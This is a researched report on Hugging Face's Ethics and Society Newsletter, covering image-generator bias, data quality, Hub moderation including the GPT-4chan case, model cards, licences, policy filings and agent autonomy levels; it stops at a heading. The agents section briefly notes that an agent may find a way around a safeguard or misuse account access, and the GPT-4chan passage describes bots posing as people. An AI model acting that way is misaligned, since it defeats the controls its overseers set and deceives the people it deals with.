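# Hugging Face's Ethics and Society Newsletter: Its Positions and Reception since 2022

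## What is the newsletter, and how did its subjects change?

Hugging Face is a company that runs the Hub, a website where people share AI models, datasets for training them, and small demonstration programs. Many of the models have open weights, meaning anyone can download the learned parameters that determine how a model behaves and run or alter the model on their own machines. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads, the Hub has been the main global platform for sharing such models since 2019. It held more than two million models by December 2025, and the second million was added in only 335 days (AI World, *Hugging Face's two million models and counting*, 2025).

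The Ethics and Society Newsletter is a series of seven blog posts that a group of Hugging Face staff wrote between September 2022 and January 2025. The posts refer repeatedly to model cards and dataset cards. Hugging Face encourages uploaders to write a model card, which states a model's intended uses, limits, biases and test results, because the model file alone reveals little about what the model is for or where it fails. A dataset card describes a dataset's sources, contents and processing. The account below draws on the texts of five issues, and on other documents for issues 2 and 5.

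### The launch and the people behind it

Hugging Face published *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* on 22 September 2022 and promised a new issue at each equinox and solstice. Margaret Mitchell signed it on behalf of the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group of people from across the company who worked together as equals. Mitchell is the company's chief ethics scientist and previously founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to *Margaret Mitchell*, an MIT Technology Review speaker biography.

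The launch issue reports no findings. Mitchell used it to explain how the company meant to approach ethics. The regulars would not publish a global list of values or principles, because they thought values depend on the project and its foreseeable effects. They would instead discuss values one project at a time. The same post still names collaboration, transparency and responsibility as founding principles of the company, and by June 2023 the regulars were calling consent one of Hugging Face's core values. So they seem to have resisted specifically a fixed code that would decide in advance which value takes priority when two conflict.

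Mitchell also thought it "critical that we are not a dedicated team". The argument was that if a company wants values to inform all its decisions, everyone involved has to share the work of learning what is at stake. The post also lists practical steps: anyone with access to the Hub could now comment publicly on models and data, the company was working on licences that address harmful uses, and that week it had added a way for users to flag a model or demo for ethical or legal problems.

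Hugging Face did have a dedicated team, though. In a post of 29 October 2025, Hugging Face (2025) celebrated its Machine Learning and Society team turning three that June, which puts the founding in June 2022, three months before Mitchell's post. The team grew out of BigScience, an open research project on large language models that the company hosted from January 2021 to May 2022, with more than a thousand participants. The team's existence does not formally contradict Mitchell's post, since Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society* describes the team, which does research and policy work, as one contributor to wider discussions of ethics across the company.

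In practice, the two groups increasingly shared people. A Hugging Face team page from September 2025 lists Yacine Jernite, who heads the team, Sasha Luccioni, Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee as members, and Mitchell, Irene Solaiman, Avijit Ghosh and Bruna Trevelin as close colleagues. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, has nine authors, four of whom are not on that page. Three of issue 6's ten authors are also missing from it, while all four of issue 7's are listed. People change jobs, so a page from 2025 is an imperfect guide to who did what in 2023. Still, the newsletter seems to have moved from an open group towards the company's specialists, which is roughly what Mitchell had hoped to avoid.

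The authorship of some issues has to be pieced together from other pages on Hugging Face. Issue 4 is unsigned, but Elizabeth Allendorf's profile includes it among her articles. Only Ghosh and Kaffee signed issue 6, while a list of articles gives its date and ten account names. Mitchell named three co-authors of issue 7 in a post. The title of issue 2 still appears on an ethics page.

| Issue | Date | Subject | Named authors |
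|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 September 2022 | Launch, and how the company would approach ethics | Mitchell |
| 2 | Between issues 1 and 3 | Bias (title: "Let's talk about bias!") | Not established |
| 3 | 2023, before issue 4 | Ethical openness | Solaiman, Pistilli, Nima Boscarino, Jernite, Allendorf, Mitchell, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Nathan Lambert, Luccioni |
| 4 | 26 June 2023 | Bias in text-to-image models | None in the text; Allendorf's profile lists it |
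| 5 | Between issues 4 and 6 | Not established | Not established |
| 6 | 24 June 2024 | Data quality | Ghosh and Kaffee, with eight further accounts on the byline |
| 7 | 13 January 2025 | AI agents | Mitchell, Ghosh, Pistilli, Luccioni |

The newsletter kept to its seasonal schedule for about a year, with four issues for the four equinoxes and solstices between September 2022 and June 2023. Only three issues came out for the next six, if the January 2025 issue counts as a late one for the winter solstice. Mitchell still called issue 7 a "seasonal newsletter", but no eighth appears to have followed by early December 2026, seven equinoxes and solstices later. The Machine Learning and Society team's catalogue of its work on Hugging Face, which runs to 25 November 2025, includes issue 7 and no later issue, but this is weak evidence on its own because the catalogue also omits the first six.

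### Issue 4: how bias gets into an image generator

A text-to-image system such as Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL-E 2 starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The model learns to do this in training by reversing noise that engineers have added to real images. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the process. By mid-2023, users were uploading thousands of such models to the Hub. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023) lists five places where bias can enter the system.

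1. The training data. Large collections of captioned images, such as LAION-5B, contain stereotypes and harmful associations, and models pick these up.
2. The filtering of that data. Developers remove unwanted images before training, and OpenAI found that this can amplify bias. Its hypothesis was that the data already showed women in more sexualised contexts, or that the filters had biases of their own.
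3. The text encoder. CLIP, the encoder behind both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, tends to treat white, middle-aged and male as the default. A prompt that leaves gender and ethnicity open can therefore come out as a white man.
4. The model's internal representation, or latent space, in which nearby points stand for similar images. Researchers had begun to push generation along directions such as gender, for instance to get a more varied set of firefighters.
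5. The output filters. Tests of Stable Diffusion's safety filter showed that it mostly caught sexual content and let violent and gory pictures through.

The entry on latent space is the weakest because it describes a way to correct bias but doesn't explain how latent space would add any. The list is still useful because it shows why cleaning the training data would not be enough. Even if a developer balanced the dataset, the encoder could bias the results again.

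The newsletter's regulars also discussed bias that doesn't concern people. They gave the prompt "a house in Beijing" to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to ERNIE-ViLG, a Chinese model, and argued from the differences between the images that training data mostly in English carries Western values.

Their remedies were mainly ways of finding bias. Interactive tools let a user compare, for example, the average face that each system produces for "janitor". Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately prompt a model to expose its failures, could show developers where to add safeguards, though the regulars admitted that the practice was ad hoc and had no benchmarks. The only open set of red-teaming prompts they knew of came from Anthropic and covered only English text. Developers could then publish the results in model cards, but there was no standard test for bias in image generators.

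The regulars raised the idea that developers could go further and build models that depict society as people wish it to be. They left it open, because somebody would have to decide whose wishes count. They were firmer that the harm from a biased picture depends on how it is used. A graphic designer who dislikes the picture can change the prompt and try again. But someone had already used DALL-E 2 to build a tool that draws police sketches of suspects, where a stereotype has far more serious consequences.

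### The study behind it

Much of this drew on *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), a project by some of the same people. Three of its four authors worked at Hugging Face. *Stable Bias* compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, which have open weights, with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI offered only as a service. A generated face does not belong to a real person, so it has no gender or ethnicity to look up, and guessing from appearance would bring in the stereotypes under study. The researchers therefore looked for a way to measure diversity without labelling any picture.

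They began with prompts that named an identity, in the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". Seventeen options for ethnicity and four for gender made 68 prompts, which produced 2,040 images across the three systems. An image-analysis model converted each image into a vector, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar vectors. One cluster might hold mostly images from prompts with "white" and "man", while another might hold mostly images from prompts with "Black" and "woman".

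Next came the jobs. The researchers took 150 occupations from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and prompted for each one alone and with each of 20 adjectives that job advertisements tend to use for men or for women. That makes 3,150 prompts and, at ten images per prompt and system, 94,500 images. Each image went to its nearest cluster. If *p*ₖ is the share of a system's images in cluster *k*, the entropy

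*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

measures how widely the images spread. With twelve clusters it runs from 0, when everything lands in one cluster, to about 3.58, when all twelve fill equally.

On the identity prompts, all three systems scored around 3.4, so each could produce varied faces on request. On the job prompts, which left identity open, Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell to 2.30, Stable Diffusion 2 to 1.86 and DALL-E 2 to 1.36. An even spread over about five clusters would score 2.30, and one over fewer than three would score 1.36. More than 97% of DALL-E 2's images of CEOs landed in the cluster of mostly white men, although women hold 29.1% of such jobs in the United States. The share of images in male-associated clusters also varied with the adjective in the prompt. It was 54.2% with "compassionate" and 78.4% with "unreasonable".

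For the final version, which appeared at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Luccioni and colleagues dropped the adjectives, used 146 occupations and 24 clusters, and sorted the occupations into fifths by the share of their workers who are women. The table gives the percentage of images in clusters defined partly by the word "woman".

| Occupations, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
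|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 comes close to the US figures for the occupations with the lowest and highest shares of women, but under-represents women in the mixed occupations between them. DALL-E 2 under-represents women across the whole range. There is a similar gap for race. In the occupations with the highest shares of Black workers, which average 22.1%, clusters associated with "Black" contained 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's.

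It is less clear whether a perfect match with the labour market would count as success, which is a numerical form of the question about "society as we wish it to be". In the March version, the authors assumed that a fair system would show the same mix of people for every occupation. By that standard, a generator that reproduced US employment figures exactly would still be biased. The final version lets readers distinguish a system that copies an existing imbalance from one that makes it worse, which is a more modest and probably more usable aim.

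The DALL-E 2 figures need the most caution. The researchers could reach that system only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, or even whether they were querying the same model from one day to the next. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a technique to diversify its images. It is also awkward that staff of a company that hosts open models found a closed competitor the worst of three, though they released their data and code. They acknowledged other limits: the captioning models they used for a separate check have biases, the identity terms reflect North America, and none of the researchers was trained in the social science of gender or ethnicity.

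The ranking has not lasted. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL-E 3, the successor, had gone past parity, showing more women than men in 28 of 30 professions, while two newer Stable Diffusion models still leaned noticeably towards men. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models and found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but still poor on racial diversity. Both studies covered Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, but only the earlier one found a marked gender skew, perhaps because the prompts and scoring differed. Bias of this sort can change a great deal between versions, so an old measurement is a poor guide to a current product. That is a good argument for the repeatable tests and up-to-date model cards that the regulars were asking for.

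### Issue 6: data fit for a purpose

A year later, the newsletter's regular writers turned from what models produce to the data that goes into them. Ghosh and Kaffee opened Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* with Google's AI search, which had recommended adding glue to pizza after Google struck a content deal with Reddit. They argued from such failures that good data must suit its intended use, and that accuracy and quantity are not enough. For example, a model that predicts heart disease needs training data with detailed patient histories, current health status and precise medication doses. In most cases it should not need patients' phone numbers or addresses, even if they are accurate.

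They offered four main criteria for data: relevance to the problem the model has to solve, comprehensive coverage of the situations it will meet, timeliness, and mitigation of bias, which means choosing data that does not encode harmful stereotypes or leave groups out. Bias had been the whole subject of issue 4 and was now one of several criteria.

The heart-disease case is persuasive because the purpose is so narrow. The definition is harder to apply to a general language model, because its developers cannot know what people will use it for. Comprehensiveness then favors collecting everything, and the relevance requirement excludes little. Ghosh and Kaffee did not address this problem directly, but some of their examples suggest a partial answer, which is to constrain how developers collect and prepare data even when its final use is open. For OBELICS, a dataset of images and text, Hugging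 Face removed images whose owners had opted out and let no image appear more than ten times. For FineWeb-Edu, it filtered the data and removed duplicates. Dataset cards would record such choices, along with the data's sources and original purpose, so that outsiders could audit them.

Ghosh and Kaffee were warier of synthetic data, which a model generates to stand in for real records. It is cheap and avoids some of the privacy problems of collecting information about people. But a biased generator passes its bias on, and a model that relies too heavily on such data can suffer "model collapse", in which it becomes overly tuned to synthetic patterns. They advised developers to mark generated content, for example with watermarks, and to use synthetic data alongside real data with careful validation. Unlike issue 4, this issue includes no experiment of its own. It refers to "numerous studies"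 to support its claim that better data directly improves models, but names only the release of one model, Yi 1.5.

### From bias to regulation?

The newsletter's subjects run from a statement of method to bias, open release, bias in images, data quality and AI agents, with issue 5 unaccounted for. This sequence does not fit well with the common description of the newsletter as moving from bias to regulation. Even if issue 5 dealt only with lawmaking, the two issues after it had other subjects. Policy does appear, usually as a minor topic. Issue 4 ends with a note on a submission to a US agency, and issue 6 links to the company's policy papers. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) addresses its recommendation against fully autonomous agents largely to those who build them.

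The newsletter's subjects seem to have changed with the technology. Its regular contributors wrote about image generators when large numbers of them were being uploaded to the Hub, about training data when a search product was visibly failing because of it, and about agents when companies began to sell them. They also continued to write about bias, which issue 7 includes among the risks of agents that learn from unequal human data or adapt too closely to one user's views.

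The catalogue on Hugging Face lists 54 items dated between issue 7 and late November 2025. The team tagged six of them "regulation", so it does not seem to have turned to regulation after issue 7 either. Nineteen items fall under sustainability, including energy ratings for AI models and a finding that open video generators differ by up to 800 times in the power they use per clip. Pistilli wrote a series of posts on consent, and in October the company published a demonstration of voice cloning that starts only after the speaker has said a consent phrase aloud. INTIMA, a benchmark published in August, tested how chatbots handle emotional attachment and found that both commercial and open models put engagement ahead of users' psychological safety. In a post on labour that month, Kaffee argued that the standard classifications of work no longer fit jobs that people share with AI. Each of these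 subjects could have filled a seasonal issue, but the work came out as separate posts, papers and tools, many under one or two names, and the shared newsletter stopped.

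## What did it mean by ethical openness, and was it practised?

Issue 3, from 2023, is about how Hugging Face should run the Hub when some uploads can do harm. Irene Solaiman, Giada Pistilli and seven co-authors called their position "ethical openness". They never defined the phrase, but they argued for the position.

The newsletter argued first that openness spreads power over AI. If anyone can download, study and adapt a model, many people can build AI around their own needs and values, and more people can look for harms. The newsletter also acknowledged that openness leaves less control over risk. How much harm a model does depends on the context, and minority communities often bear more of it. The newsletter therefore rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of release and called for "more levers of control" over how people share and reuse models. It said such levers would allow more openness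 overall, presumably because a developer who would otherwise keep a model private could release it under conditions.

The premise about context is probably right, but it makes the host's job harder. Hugging Face can inspect a model's files and card, but it usually can't see how people use the model after downloading it. The more the harm depends on use, the less the company can judge from the upload. It can judge Spaces, the demonstration programs on the Hub, more easily because people run them through its website.

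The newsletter described a plan to examine where an item came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. It also announced six tags, based on an analysis of user-contributed Spaces, to help users find good work.

- *Rigorous* work examines failures, for example through bias audits, protects privacy and tells users about its limitations.
- *Consentful* work supports the self-determination of the people who use a technology or whom it affects.
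- *Socially conscious* work shows how technology can help social, environmental or scientific efforts.
- *Sustainable* work looks for ways to reduce machine learning's ecological cost.
- *Inclusive* work widens the range of people who build AI and benefit from it.
- *Inquisitive* work examines inequalities and power structures.

These tags only mark good examples. A missing tag doesn't warn users that a project ignores consent, so harmful items are left to moderation.

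### From a flag to a block

Moderation usually starts when a user reports a model, dataset or Space. According to Hugging Face's current help page, *Moderation*, the user gives a reason (an ethical issue, a legal issue, something that doesn't work, or "other") and a description. The report opens a public discussion on the item's page. Issue 3 asked owners to make reasonable efforts to address such reports.

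Staff also use these discussions to put pressure on owners. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that Hugging Face had received several reports about it. No-mad wrote that the owner might not control how people used the Space but was responsible for keeping it within the law and the site's guidelines. No-mad asked for guardrails, suggested that the Space stop storing every picture it produced, and warned of further action if nothing changed.

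If users flag a model as high risk, the company considers stronger measures. It can make the model less visible in the trending tab and in feeds. It can ask the owner to make the model private or to gate it, so that people must request access or accept terms before downloading. As a last resort, it can disable access. The newsletter gives no thresholds for choosing between these measures and no deadlines for owners to comply.

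Much of this deliberately depends on the owner's cooperation. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face promised to focus on collaborative solutions and to intervene "only when necessary". Even the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of violent or sexual content, needs the owner's approval when another user proposes it. Visitors can click through the warning or turn off such warnings in their settings. The tag helps people avoid content they don't want to see, but it does not address misuse.

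Public reports work well for disputes about bias, because other users may have evidence to add. They seem a poor fit for someone who discovers that a model generates sexual images of them, because that person would have to describe the problem publicly. Oddly, reports about individual comments go to the moderation team for review.

### GPT-4chan

The best-documented case is from June 2022. It predates issue 3, and the newsletter itself, so several of the safeguards did not yet exist.

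Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, further trained an open language model, GPT-J, on posts from a 4chan board known for racist and antisemitic content. Bots running the resulting model, GPT-4chan, posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts on that board in a few days. On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the experiment and released the model on the Hub, according to The Gradient, an online AI magazine. He had contacted Hugging Face beforehand. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that gating had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked for a delay.

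Users could not yet flag a model, so they complained on Twitter and on the model's page. In *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on that page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement. Kilcher asked for an example of a concrete harm that someone could not already cause with older open models.

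Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, joined the discussion and called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But after much internal debate, the company had decided to keep the model up, provided that the model card and video clearly warned about its problems and that the company disabled the widget that let visitors try the model in a browser. Delangue thought researchers could use the model to learn what such training data does, and perhaps how to remove similar text from other models' data.

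Delangue also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This was a weak reason because, as The Gradient pointed out, all of these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. A model that had forgotten some misconceptions and answered more randomly would therefore score higher without being more truthful in any useful sense.

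Other users objected that downloads were more dangerous than the widget. A visitor could use the widget to generate one reply at a time, while anyone who downloaded the model could automate thousands, as Kilcher had just done. They wanted the company to block the model until gating was ready. Delangue soon announced that staff had "rushed" out gating and enabled it for GPT-4chan. The company then blocked downloads indefinitely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan*. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user put a copy on the Internet Archive.

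The model looked bad on two of issue 3's three tests, origin and use, from the first day. The strongest point in its favour was the developer's handling of it. The model card was candid about offensive outputs and strongly advised against deployment without strict limits, but Kilcher had already deployed the model. Hugging Face's first decision seems to have given the card too much weight.

The order of the steps was also a problem. Starting gently and escalating makes sense for a harm that builds up slowly, or for a Space that the company can switch off. But when weights are downloadable, people can make more copies each day the company delays, and nobody can recall them. For a model like this one, blocking access first and relaxing the restriction later would have been safer, and this is roughly what the users in KCramer's discussion were asking for.

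### Model cards and licences

A good model card makes it easier to hold people to account. If a developer has written down what a model is for and where it fails, users can't easily plead ignorance, and critics can check the developer's statements against the model's behaviour. But a card is only advisory, whereas a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, makes listed harmful uses a breach of its terms. Issue 3 promoted these licences and gave as examples BLOOM, the language model from the BigScience project, and BigCode, a project on models that write software.

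These instruments were meant to support one another. According to Hugging Face's summary of the June 2023 paper *Stronger Together*, a project can state its values in an ethical charter, give them legal force through a licence, and make the system transparent through technical documentation.

The main objection to RAIL is that it conflicts with the usual meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires licences to permit use for any purpose, and a RAIL forbids some purposes. One practical reason for the rule is that developers combine many components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, somebody would have to check them all and interpret the vaguer terms. In June 2024, during the drafting of the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024), Alek Tarkowski noted that the status of responsible AI licences still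 needed resolving. This mattered legally because some restrictive licences were becoming more common, and lawmakers might have to consider whether to exempt them from regulation too.

The reasoning in issue 3 provides a defence of RAIL. If the alternative is no public model at all, releasing one with a few forbidden uses gives people more access. This fairly answers the objection that RAIL makes AI less open, but it doesn't show that the result should be called "open source". The defence also depends on the restrictions having some effect, and a licence is more likely to deter a company with lawyers than an anonymous person running a harassment bot.

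RAIL licences do not appear to be gaining share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* examined 2,875 heavily downloaded models in detail. Licences with an acceptable-use policy, a category that presumably includes RAIL, covered 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. The paper reports that licences with use conditions had increased, but its own table shows this category's share of downloads falling. In 2025, models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads.

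Gating has grown from almost nothing in 2022 to about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. This is only weak evidence that ethical openness is spreading, because the figure includes major commercial models such as Meta's Llama series, and a company can have business reasons for making users accept its terms.

### How much do developers disclose?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of model cards, provides a baseline from just after the newsletter began. On 1 October 2022, the Hub had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords that marked each standard section.

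| Section | Share of all cards with it (%) | Share among the top 100 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Counting models without cards, only about one model in thirteen had a limitations section. Popular models did better, but most of their cards still lacked one. Completion rates were also falling, except for the training and environmental sections.

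Writing a model card takes little time. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them in about 40 minutes each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, so developers may have a selfish reason to write cards. Knowing what to put in them is probably harder, since an internal study at Hugging Face had found that people struggled most with the sections on limitations and uses.

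Later studies suggest that developers still favour technical details over risks. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (2024) examined 7,903 Hub projects and found that those documenting risks also tended to report evaluations. But among 789 entries on the site's most popular competitive leaderboard, the high performers showed less accountability. Competition for a high score may give developers little reason to discuss risks.

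*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards for varied models. More than 90% gave the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, about 60% named out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how far people can explain the model's outputs. The sample is too small and too different from the 2022 one to tell whether cards have improved.

The evidence of change is better for training data, and it shows a move away from openness. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, from November 2025, reports that models with disclosed and available training data received 79.3% of downloads up to 2022, 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and just under 40% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, models that had only open weights drew more downloads than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires detailed information about training data.

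Solaiman, Jernite, Ghosh and Kaffee, who all wrote for the newsletter, were among the study's authors, so the company's own specialists helped to document the decline. The figures are based on downloads. They don't show that individual developers became more secretive, because downloads also shifted from small models that analyse text or images to larger ones that generate new content. The study attributes the decline to developers having more reason to restrict access as models become larger and more commercially valuable. Encouragement from Hugging Face does not seem to have been enough to overcome that incentive.

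The company could require a completed model card before it accepts an upload, but many people would probably paste in standard text. In the 2022 study, software had apparently written 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Automatically written text is useful for a carbon estimate, which a program can calculate, but much less useful for explaining how a model might hurt someone.

### Moderation in practice

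Because flags on the Hub are public, researchers can study how people use them. Kaffee published a first study, *Reports on the Hub*, on Hugging Face in June 2024, and described the practice in its subtitle as "self-governance" in open-source AI. The term is reasonable because the process begins with users and owners, but the company still writes the rules and can overrule both.

Those rules have become fairly specific. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), a record on a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the policy to 10 April 2025 and shows no change between its first capture in May 2026 and its latest that October. In a July 2026 letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan quoted the policy's bans on sexual content created "without explicit consent" and on any sexual content involving minors. Consent was also the central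 value of the June 2023 revision. The policy also restricts malware, cryptomining and attempts to manipulate the Hub's popularity figures.

The text quoted by ConductAtlas provides for immediate action against clear violations, which leaves less room for the patient negotiation described in issue 3. Staff can lower an item's ranking, remove it, disable access or close the account. Another clause still allows case-by-case judgement. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face can act against content outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks.

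Discretion of this kind can produce inconsistent decisions. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A co-founder justified one removal partly by the company's ban on impersonation without consent, yet similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Context might justify treating the two politicians differently, but the company should then explain why, especially if it wants other users to learn from its decisions.

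The rules should be easier to apply to Spaces, since people use these through Hugging Face's website. But AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined nearly 500 Spaces and found evidence of output moderation in only 3%. Hugging Face has reportedly replied that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, which leaves moderation to the owners of individual Spaces.

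## What did it ask of lawmakers and developers, and how did it treat closed labs?

The newsletter contains little about law. Its writers made their case to governments in separate filings, which Hugging Face lists on a policy page. The company says this work draws on the Ethics and Society regulars, its lawyers and its engineers, not on a communications department. The filings are therefore a reasonable guide to what the people behind the newsletter wanted from lawmakers, although a chief executive's testimony is also a chance to promote the company.

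### Duties for developers, and help for the small ones

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, asked for ideas on holding AI developers accountable. Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman wrote Hugging Face's reply that June.

Jernite and Solaiman pointed out that researchers had designed benchmarks to compare scientific ideas in the open, but companies were now using similar tests to sell products. A high score doesn't show that a system can do the job a buyer has in mind, and outsiders can't check a score that a company produces in private. Jernite and Solaiman wanted developers to show that their system works in a well-defined application, that they have tried to limit discrimination, and that users get basic security guarantees. They argued that nobody should commercially deploy a model that hasn't been evaluated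 for both performance and risk.

Developers could do some of this themselves by writing documentation. If outsiders can't inspect the training data, developers should at least disclose when and where they collected it and how they processed it. But Jernite and Solaiman thought a small technical team would miss things however hard it tried, so they also asked for outside audits, with the results kept in a central repository that is as open as possible. Companies should not withhold technical details from auditors as trade secrets. They should also mark changes to the models behind their products and ideally let people return to earlier versions. Otherwise a company can patch a reported example without fixing the underlying fault.

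They preferred updating existing rules on matters such as discrimination and liability to passing a single AI law, and they supported a federal privacy law. They worried most about the cost of regulation, because a large company can pay for lawyers and certification much more easily than a university or small business. They asked for help with compliance and a carefully chosen threshold for formal certification, and they warned against rules that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping AI.

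This position is coherent, but it also suits a company that hosts other people's models, because audits and data disclosure reveal more of a closed lab's secrets than an open project's. The position is also stricter than the company's own practice, since people can upload a model to the Hub without writing a model card.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took a similar position before the House science committee later that month. In the *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he asked Congress to give more money to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, so that it could write versions for particular systems such as language models. He also supported a national research resource that would help academics and small companies get computing power. As evidence of good practice, he cited more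 than 250,000 model cards on the Hub. That number is weak evidence of their quality. In the 2022 study of model cards, fewer than a fifth had a section on limitations.

In September 2023 Delangue was one of 22 people invited to the Senate's first forum on AI. Solaiman described the company's priorities by email in *What to know about Congress's inaugural AI meeting* (2023), and again asked for more research infrastructure of the kind NIST provides. Margaret Mitchell gave a statement to another forum that November. The following year she testified to a Senate subcommittee as a former Google researcher. In *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), she named four gaps in how the industry works: understanding how a model's inputs affect its outputs, measuring data and systems rigorously, exercising foresight and due diligence, and being transparent. The first is close to the argument about data quality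 in issue 6, published three months earlier.

The later filings have a different emphasis. In March 2025 the company advised the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, and The Digital Insider's *Hugging Face calls for open-source focus in the AI Action Plan* reported that the first of its three proposals was to strengthen open-source AI. The filings from early 2026 concern scientific research, the security of AI agents, and the workforce for a government science programme. The new administration was asking different questions, so the change of subject isn't good evidence of a retreat from accountability. The filings' patriotic language wasn't new. Delangue had told the House in 2023 that open-source AI was "extremely aligned with the American values and interests", according to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*.

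### What EU law requires of open models

The EU AI Act affects the models on the Hub more directly than any other law. Hugging Face commented on the proposed Act in July 2023 and later on three drafts of the Act's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply.

Developers of such models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties, but must still comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, as Hugging Face explained in a guide for open-source developers in August 2025. The company had published such a summary for its own SmolLM3 model in July. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing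 a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the largest open models are not exempt.

This is fairly close to what Jernite and Solaiman had wanted, with lighter paperwork for small developers and some disclosure of data from everyone. Hugging Face described the documents that open developers can skip as "redundant". That is fair if the developer has already published the same information, but many cards on the Hub don't include enough detail. The licence condition also gives the dispute over RAIL practical consequences, because a developer who forbids harmful uses may have to show that the licence still counts as free and open source.

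### Five levels of control

The newsletter made its most definite request to developers. In issue 7, from January 2025, Hugging Face recommended that nobody develop fully autonomous AI agents. Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Giada Pistilli and Sasha Luccioni began with a scale of autonomy, because people were using "agent" for everything from a chatbot that answers one question to a program that works through a long task.

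| Level | What the model does | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output without affecting what the program does next | The developer decides everything the system can do, and when |
| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | The developer decides what the system can do; the system decides when |
| Tool call | Determines how a function runs | The developer decides what the system can do and when; the system decides how |
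| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue, and with which step | The developer supplies the broad functions; the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The developer defines the broad functions; the system controls everything it can actually do, and when |

Suppose a shop uses a model to handle complaints. At the lowest level, the model summarises an email for an employee. As a router, it sends the email to the refunds or repairs department. With a tool call, it fills in the order number for a database search. As a multi-step agent, it can search for the order, issue a refund and write to the customer, continuing until it classifies the case as closed. As a fully autonomous agent, it can write a new program if it has no suitable function for an unusual complaint, and the shop may not know what that program does until it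 has run.

Mitchell and her coauthors argued that the risk to people grows as they give up control, partly because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete twenty steps without an error only about 36% of the time. The access an agent needs also creates risk, since an agent that can make purchases from a bank account could also empty it. Individually safe actions can combine into a harmful one, and an agent may find a way around a safeguard. People also tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. Below the top level of autonomy, the developer controls the code and can, for example, block the agent from contacting strangers, but it is much harder to block a method the agent has not yet devised.

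The authors thought semi-autonomous agents might be worth the risk, depending on their tasks and how much control people keep. They also asked for better evaluations, research on how different users' agents affect one another, and clear notice when people are dealing with an agent.

### Is the top level really the problem?

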